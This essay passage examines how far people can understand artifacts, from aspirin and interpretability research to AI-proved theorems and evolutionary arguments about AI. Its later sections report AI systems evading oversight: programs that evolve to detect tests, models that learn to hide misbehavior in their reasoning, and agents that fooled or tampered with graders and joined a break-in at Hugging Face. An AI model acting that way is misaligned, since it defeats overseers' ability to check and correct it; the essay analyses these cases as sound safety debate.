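Doctors have prescribed many drugs without knowing how they worked. The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but only in 1971 did the pharmacologist John Vane discover that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. For 70 years doctors had little to go on except aspirin's record, but that record clearly gave them good reason to expect it to relieve a headache. Durán and Formanek's view fits this case well.

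Thalidomide fits the opponents' view. A West German company started selling it as a sedative in 1957, and adults who took it slept well and rarely came to serious harm, even from an overdose. Pregnant women also took it for nausea, but the evidence of its safety came from adults and did not reveal the danger to embryos. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often with short or missing limbs, before the company withdrew it in West Germany in 1961.

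The harm thalidomide did to embryos might have been prevented without an explanation of how the drug caused it. Researchers identified the main protein involved only in 2010. By then American doctors had been prescribing the drug again for more than ten years, first for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. They did not know the mechanism, but they knew the drug was dangerous during pregnancy and could keep patients from taking it then. Tests on pregnant animals might have revealed this danger earlier if the company had thought to do enough of them.

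Knowing a mechanism can also make people too confident. Vane's discovery explained why aspirin irritates the stomach, since some prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining. Chemists later found that the body makes prostaglandins with two similar enzymes, and drug companies designed painkillers that mainly block the one more closely linked to inflammation. One of them, rofecoxib, went on sale in 1999 as Vioxx. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The explanation behind the drug was correct but incomplete, because it missed an important effect on the heart and blood vessels.

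As with manioc, a good record justifies trust only while conditions stay much the same and somebody notices any harm. Even a partial explanation helps people see which changes in conditions matter. Conditions are harder to keep the same for an AI model than for a drug. A drug remains the same molecule, and people take it for a limited number of illnesses, while users can give a language model any text they like.

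### Looking inside AI models

Schliesser observes that opacity is in the news because of the ideal of "glassbox" AI, the opposite of a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to approach this ideal by working out what the parts of a trained network do.

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, and traced how the features affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. For this one question, they could explain the answer, predict the effect of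 a change, and make the change on purpose, so they passed all three tests of comprehension.

Researchers studied how a language model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People who want to know how a model works therefore cannot rely on its explanation alone.

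The researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, and the result captured only part of the computation. The researchers also chose the prompts, and the model's behavior as a whole is probably much harder to explain on average.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean that researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the features in the medium-sized one. They also still have to learn how the features they find work together.

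Leading researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether full understanding was a realistic goal. Amodei hoped for reliable ways to diagnose a model's problems within five to ten years, but feared that AI would become extremely powerful before then. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they helped solve them.

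Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI still aimed for complete explanations, but thought that researchers might have to train networks differently to get them. In November 2025 they described small language models in which training had forced most of the weights to zero, so that each unit affected only a few others. They could trace every step one of these models took to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. Limiting the connections restores some of the separation between parts that Simon thought people need in order to understand a complex system. But such models took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability.

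By late 2026 the most capable models were becoming harder to oversee, even as these methods improved. Gao's results suggest that part of the difficulty comes from how companies choose to train their models rather than from a fixed limit on what people can understand. But the extra cost gives companies a strong reason not to change their training, as the second premise suggests.

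## How far human comprehension can stretch, and how it shrinks

Anthropic's researchers could explain some of a language model's answers but not most of them, and nobody knows how many they will eventually be able to explain. Some philosophers believe that parts of the world will stay beyond human understanding however long people study them. If an artifact could be permanently beyond understanding too, the argument's first premise would always be true of it.

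### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for a permanent limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never reach that property. Rats cannot conceive of some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot conceive of some things that people can. The things a rat cannot conceive of are no less real for that. Human minds evolved too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can grasp everything. He applies the idea to consciousness:

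1. Some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces conscious experience.
2. People could form a concept of this property only by looking into their own minds, by observing the brain, or by inferring it from what they observe.
3. Looking inward reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Observing the brain reveals things in space, such as cells and electric currents, but no experiences.
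5. Inference from these observations leads only to more physical properties, because those are enough to explain what observers see.
6. People are therefore cognitively closed to the property that links the brain to experience.

The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because scientists can ask people what they are experiencing during a brain scan and look for a theory that covers both the scans and the reports.

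Dennett attacked the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas people can ask how brains produce experience. He also argued that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and that some series of sentences presumably gives the best possible explanation of consciousness. McGinn would therefore have to explain why nobody could understand that series.

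This reply is good if the obstacle is a single idea that no human mind can form, but weaker if it is the length of an explanation. A person may understand every sentence of an explanation that fills a library and still not see how the sentences fit together. Creel noted the same problem with lines of code.

Artifacts mostly present the second obstacle. The makers of a neural network understand its arithmetic and lack only an overview of it. McGinn's argument gives little reason to think that people cannot form the concepts needed to understand such a network, though it may be essentially opaque if every multiplication matters. The exception would be a network that had learned a concept people cannot form.

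### Minds with tools

Nobody can see ultraviolet light or feel a gravitational wave, yet physicists study both with instruments. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that people similarly overcome the limits of their intellects with writing, mathematics, metaphors, computers and one another's help. In an article for The Conversation, Boudry therefore distinguishes what an unaided brain can understand from what a brain with tools can. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, accepts that biology shapes how people think, but argues that it doesn't follow that some things are beyond their understanding.

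Boudry and his co-authors also distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. The equations of quantum mechanics predict experimental results to many decimal places, but many physicists admit they cannot picture what the equations describe. The three tests of comprehension don't require such a picture, so an engineer who passes them understands a quantum device even if it always seems strange.

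People can combine these tools and keep inventing new ones, so the possible combinations have no obvious end. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could ever show this. The demand works well against McGinn, who claims to know that a limit exists, but it gives no reason to think there isn't one. The physicist David Deutsch is more confident. According to Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, he believes that nothing worth understanding will remain a mystery forever, but the astronomer Martin Rees disputes this.

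Wiener's worry about delay also remains. An explanation that arrived in a hundred years would refute McGinn but come too late for the people who depend on the machine now. Some tools also extend what people can do but not what they understand. A shopkeeper with a calculator, for example, gets the right totals without learning any arithmetic.

### Understanding spread over thousands of people

In 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered three years earlier. The paper had 5,154 authors. The physics took up nine pages, and the list of authors and their institutions another 24. No single author could have explained every magnet, detector and line of code that contributed to the result.

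The philosopher John Hardwig raised the problem in 1985, using a physics paper with 99 authors. He argued that either each physicist can know the result without having most of the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

A group can pass the three tests of comprehension even if no member can pass them alone. When asked how the measured mass would change if a certain detector ran two degrees warmer, a team of physicists can send the question to someone who knows that detector, then pass the answer to the people who do the statistics. This works because physicists have divided the experiment into parts that affect one another in only a few well-known ways, like the rooms in Simon's building. It works less well for questions about how all the parts behave together, as at Three Mile Island.

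A group can also lose its understanding when its members retire or die. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Their proof fills several hundred articles and well over 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was finished, but one large case had no complete proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,000 pages. Gorenstein and two colleagues had meanwhile started to write a shorter and better organized proof, which others are still working on. Few young mathematicians were learning how the original articles fitted together, and without that knowledge the articles are of little use, even if they are correct.

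### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn ideas that a machine found by itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters.

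AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and her colleagues took positions in which the program preferred one line of play to a clearly worse one, and looked for patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the better line. Each pattern was a candidate concept. Concepts had to be new, so the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and dropped patterns that the human games could account for. Concepts also had to be teachable, so the researchers checked whether a less trained version of the program could learn them from example positions.

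The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally they tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that is new to people but that they can grasp.

This is direct but limited evidence against the idea that a machine's concepts must be beyond human understanding. Only four players took part, and all of them saw AlphaZero's choices, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. A more important limitation is that the filter for teachability removed the ideas that even another copy of the program could not learn from examples, and people would probably find those hardest. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not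 how many they can't learn. A player can also find the right move without being able to explain why it is right.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

A mathematical proof is an artifact meant to establish that a statement is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to almost 2,000 arrangements of countries and used a computer to check these for about 1,200 hours, because no person could have checked them all by hand.

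In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem because he thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look through it and verify each step. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a brilliant colleague named Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought relying on a computer was much the same, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof", because part of the support for the theorem is evidence about a machine.

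Appel and Haken did understand their method, however. They could explain why checking those arrangements would settle the question, but they could not check them all themselves. Conversely, a patient student can check every line of a proof without understanding the idea behind it.

Mathematicians have since reduced the need to trust a computer blindly by writing proofs in the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-color theorem in 2005. Lean is now the most popular proof assistant, and in 2026 AI models began to produce Lean proofs of famous conjectures faster than people could read them.

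One of these concerns polytopes, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube meets this limit exactly, with a diameter of 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds the limit by about 5 percent. This left a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which the limit is some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions.

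Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that the open online collaboration he ran in 2010 did not solve the problem. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the conjecture, which is 57 pages long according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Specialists exchanged emails about the disproof within days, and one of them, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study it.

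Someone who knows the surrounding field can use a theorem quite well without knowing why it is true. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts, who works on related algorithms, believed the result before reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she could still explain its consequences. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the result implies that the traditional form of the method cannot always be fast. But the software companies use departs from this form, and Huiberts had already helped prove that one such departure makes the method fast.

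An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the disproof has a number of dimensions equal to 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros. Writing it out at one digit per second would take more than 300 billion years. No person or computer will ever inspect such a shape, but a mathematician can read 57 pages about it. Size alone therefore does not put an object beyond understanding.

### The Riemann hypothesis

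The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple formula's estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. On November 20, 2026, he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a written paper. He said a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length was 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every day would need more than eight years to finish it.

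Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library. Several independently written programs then accepted every step. Two of these programs have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof.

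However, hardly anyone could say why the hypothesis was true. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics that Claude had used, and he wrote that the model had "far outpaced" him near the end. A few days later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). For a short time, the proof was close to an unintelligible artifact in the strict sense.

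Mathematicians began to change this almost at once. By November 22, Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft, with help from three companies' AI systems, that explains the proof in more traditional terms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how the draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a certain sum over powers of primes. The draft's derivation of that inequality relies on 13 assumptions that it does not prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that also passed all the checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

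*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. According to the guide, the difficulty lies in one estimate about primes that draws on ideas from many parts of number theory, and the steps from this estimate to the hypothesis are well understood. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation on December 2 but left the hardest arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, then, people could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not explain why the estimate holds in terms they could follow. Interest was high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture about the proof in Cambridge on December 1.

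Two weeks is too short to tell whether people will be able to explain everything in the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. People have already come to understand other AI results. Human experts worked through a proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). An AI model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be run backward. Checking the counterexample takes only some algebra, but the algebra doesn't show where the formula came from. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, set out to make sense of the counterexample.

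These cases support Boudry and his co-authors, because mathematicians are using new tools, including the AI models themselves, to understand what the models produced. But the tools can mislead them. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper shows that they do not correspond. Someone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have relied on an argument that nobody had checked.

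### What a proof is for

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They stated that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In June 2026, Michael Harris had similarly written in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

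In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share. A traditional proof lets mathematicians check a result for themselves, which was also Tymoczko's concern. They admit that such proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

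"Empty" seems too strong a word for the Riemann proof. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of them now hold without that assumption. But the Fields medalists are right that knowing the hypothesis is true is only part of what mathematicians wanted. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

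Proofs are also much safer to leave unexplained than other artifacts. A proof only has to establish its theorem, and a program can check completely whether it does. Nobody can check a drug or an aircraft that completely, so a Lean certificate is a poor model for trust in machines that act in the world.

### Believing that one understands

Experiments support Frank Keil's view that people overrate their understanding of everyday machines. He and Leonid Rozenblit named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), a report on 12 studies. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated their understanding of 48 things on a scale from 1 to 7. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a helicopter, and rated themselves again. They then answered a harder question, such as how a helicopter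 goes from hovering to flying forward. On average, their ratings fell as they discovered what they could not explain.

Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the fall in ratings came from a general loss of confidence after a difficult task by asking about other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures, such as baking cookies, or for the plots of films. People notice at once when they don't know a capital, but someone who can see a zipper's parts moving may mistake what is visible for what they know. The studies measured what people, mostly American students, thought of their own understanding, not how well they would manage if a device broke.

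Other people's knowledge can add to the illusion of understanding. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding a little higher when they were told that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they had not seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when they were told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. If the same holds for technology, people may feel that they roughly understand a machine because they assume its makers do.

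### Losing skill

In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four clinics in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for only some patients.

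Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the difference is real, a few months of using the system reduced their detection rate without it by about a fifth.

But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The study measured competence at spotting growths, not comprehension. A doctor may get worse at noticing a faint patch on a screen and still understand adenomas just as well.

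In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured comprehension more directly. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with a software library they had not used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just done.

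The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to supervise a machine that writes it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last for months or close with practice. The assistant in the experiment answered questions in a chat window, whereas newer agents write whole programs by themselves and may leave their users with less to learn from.

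Scores varied widely among the programmers who used the assistant. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40 percent. The groups that asked it to explain the ideas behind the library, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65 percent or more. An employer who checked only whether the code ran could not have seen this difference. Each group contained only a few people, though, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

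## Domesticated and feral evolution of artifacts

The argument's third premise is that makers who lack understanding can select only by outward results, as an employer does by keeping whatever code runs, whether or not anyone understands it. The fourth is that selection can favor things that are bad for people. How worrying this is depends partly on who controls the selection. Dog breeders selected by outward results for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and mostly got dogs that suited them. Natural selection, which nobody controls, has produced parasites such as tapeworms.

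Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control which animals reproduce. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral. By this standard, as Boudry and Friederich point out, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. The evolution of an artifact is domesticated while people decide which versions to copy, and feral once versions spread without people choosing them. Computer viruses spread without permission, but most of them never change as they spread, so they don't evolve by themselves.

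### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become the main force shaping AI, because AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, he concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

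"Selfish" here describes behavior, not motives. An organism behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information, such as its genes, at the expense of others. When a lion kills a rival's cubs, their mother will mate again sooner, but the lion does not need to know this for its behavior to be selfish.

Hendrycks imagined one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company telling its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser instruction has more options, and will sometimes find a profitable one that the other agent has to reject. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. Similar pressure favors systems that are hard to turn off. People can easily shut down a system that nothing depends on, so the systems that last will tend to be the ones that daily operations rely on.

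In this story, a dangerous machine can arise without anyone wanting one, just as nobody in Butler's letter wanted to become a machine's servant. Hendrycks thought competition had already made AI harder to oversee. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning later overtook such programs because it performed better, although nobody could inspect the resulting systems in the same way. This is good evidence for the argument's second premise, that performance brings rewards and intelligibility does not.

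It is weaker evidence that AI systems will become dangerous. By Hendrycks's definition, a program is often selfish if it does a task so well that someone loses a job. Such a program need not resist being switched off, so evidence that selection favors this mild selfishness is not evidence that selection favors the kind people fear.

### What breeders select for

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think this establishes very little, because both wolves and spaniels meet them. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. People often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's chances of leaving descendants. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense that includes breeding to show that it applies to AI, then in a narrow sense that excludes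 breeding to argue that it leads to selfishness.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He wrote in an appendix that people who choose among AI systems usually choose what keeps them competitive rather than what is safest, so he saw no useful difference between artificial and natural selection in this case. But competition can reward safety too. Boudry and Friederich point out that airliners and nuclear reactors became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

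But aviation may be a poor guide to AI. Plane crashes are widely reported, and AI models change much faster than the airliners Downer studied. Boudry and Friederich themselves list reasons why regulation may work less well for AI, including its wide range of uses and its opacity.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Breeders produced fighting dogs as well as spaniels, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

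Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral systems. They expect that AI systems would seek dominance and resist people's attempts to switch them off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They add that an intelligent system might plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. This would make the process less Darwinian, but no safer for people unless the system's plans took human interests into account.

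### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral evolution, and Boudry noted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the three appeared to agree with him on this point.

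Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, was a small ecosystem of this kind. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, with occasional errors, and let the copies compete for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions because it had lost the code for copying and used its neighbors' instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, improves AI agents that write software. A language model rewrites an agent's code, and the system tests the new version and may use it as a parent for others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought that such methods were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagreed in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people had chosen the programming tests that largely determined which agents became parents.

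The three scientists had two main reasons to doubt that people would stay in control. One is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape it, as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Antibiotics select for resistance in this way when they kill most of the bacteria in a patient and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

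Suppose a million programs each make one copy of themselves a day, and a daily scan deletes 99 percent of them. Within four days almost none will be left. But if one program can hide well enough that the scan deletes only a third of its kind, its descendants will increase by a third each day on average. After about seven weeks there will be a million programs again, nearly all of them able to hide.

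Charles Ofria ran into this problem with Avida, another world of self-copying programs. He wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs eventually sped up anyway, because they had evolved to detect the test conditions and stop copying during the test. This took no thought or intention on their part, since Ofria's method deleted the faster mutants except those that happened to behave this way.

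The other reason is that farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow get past a fence, whereas AI companies select for cognitive ability, which could help a system get around the people who control it. Boudry replied that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that a system can become more capable without acquiring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only suggest moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and find security flaws, which are skills an escape would require, whatever the reason for it.

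Müller and his co-authors also argued that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for popularity or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replied that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and medieval crops. He added that if a criminal breeds a harmful AI system, the harm comes from the criminal's wishes, just as the harm from an addictive cigarette comes from a tobacco company's wish for profit. He is right about where such harm comes from, but cigarettes are also a clear case of the fourth premise, because tobacco companies fully controlled which cigarettes they made, and what sold best was bad for buyers.

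Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents, though he thinks some will probably get loose one day. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down feral ones and neither side winning for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reason is that a parasite needs its host, so the comparison is reassuring only while feral systems need people to supply electricity and repair computers.

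### What outward results leave out

In July 2026 PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, along with *Reply to Boudry*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) wrote in the reply that people's evaluation of increasingly complex systems would "inevitably be 'phenotypic'", a term that refers to an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. They meant that testers can judge such a system only by what it does, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures.

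Flight software poses the same problem, but people use AI models so much that even a very rare failure soon appears. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If users then hold 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry granted that the point was "probably true, and not without risk", but replied that breeders had always worked this way, selecting dogs for their traits without knowing any genetics or embryology. He and Friederich had already written that if AI became more opaque, engineers would return to an earlier stage of technology that relied more on trial and error.

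His concession connects unintelligibility with evolution. Understanding a design lets its maker reject it for what it would do in a situation that has not yet occurred. Without that understanding, the maker can reject it only for what it has already done, and has no reason to prefer either of two versions that behave the same way in every test, even if one would be disastrous elsewhere. Controlling which systems reproduce therefore controls only the traits that show up in tests. Other traits can change unnoticed, even if nobody has ever copied the system without permission.

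Selection by outward results can even make a hidden problem worse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer, penalizing them when that reasoning revealed misbehavior. The researchers controlled the whole process, much as Ofria controlled his tests, but they selected against misbehavior they could see. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehavior instead of giving it up.

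Boudry treats the retraining of deceptive models as a sign that domestication is working, because companies select against deception when they find it. This experiment suggests that retraining works only if it removes the cause of the behavior, and a company that looks only at outward results cannot easily tell whether it has removed the cause or the symptom.

### Does the dog comparison hold?

Boudry is right that breeders don't need to know how a trait works to select for it. Selection works when the trait they can see is closely tied to the one they want. For example, a dog that has been gentle with children for years will probably be gentle tomorrow.

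Breeding for outward traits can also change other traits. The essay *Are AIs Like Animals?* gives the example of the silver fox. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia bred foxes for tameness, and some of the descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats, although the founding foxes may already have carried some of these traits. Other side effects are harmful. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent chips, but withdrew it in 1970 because it also contained high levels of natural toxins. Chemists could identify the problem by measuring the toxins, but nobody has a comparable test for a neural network's tendency to misbehave in situations that testers did not think of.

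As with manioc, slow and local use also gave people a chance to notice harm from dogs before it spread. Breeders changed dogs over many generations, and a vicious dog could hurt only the people near it. By contrast, a company can give a new AI model to millions of users in a day, and every copy has the same hidden traits.

Finally, an AI agent can sometimes work out what its testers are looking for. A dog may steal food when nobody is watching, but it cannot work out what a breeder is looking for. The comparison with dogs therefore supports the view that breeders can control a trait without understanding its mechanism, but it gives little reason to expect that tests will reveal what AI companies need to know.

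### Agents that do not wait for questions

Boudry argues that people who fear AI confuse the narrow targets that people give a program with an animal's lasting drives, including the drive to preserve itself. He writes that current AI systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

This is true of a model that nobody is running, and it described the early chatbots well, but it is misleading about the agents of late 2026. A person gives an agent a goal once, and the agent may then work for hours or days, choosing the steps itself. In September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow.

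Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation involving roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A commenter on Boudry's essay took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

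That goes too far, because people started these agents and gave them their task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents left copies that then varied and competed. They acted more like systems pursuing a good grade than like animals trying to survive. Boudry may therefore still be right that AI systems lack the drives of evolved creatures. But the break-in shows that an AI system can do serious harm without such drives, so their absence is less reassuring than he suggests.

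He also argues that once a model is in use, its future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. Before that, however, developers use grades to help decide which behavior to reinforce and which model to release. If fooling the grader raises a model's grade, they may select for deception without meaning to.

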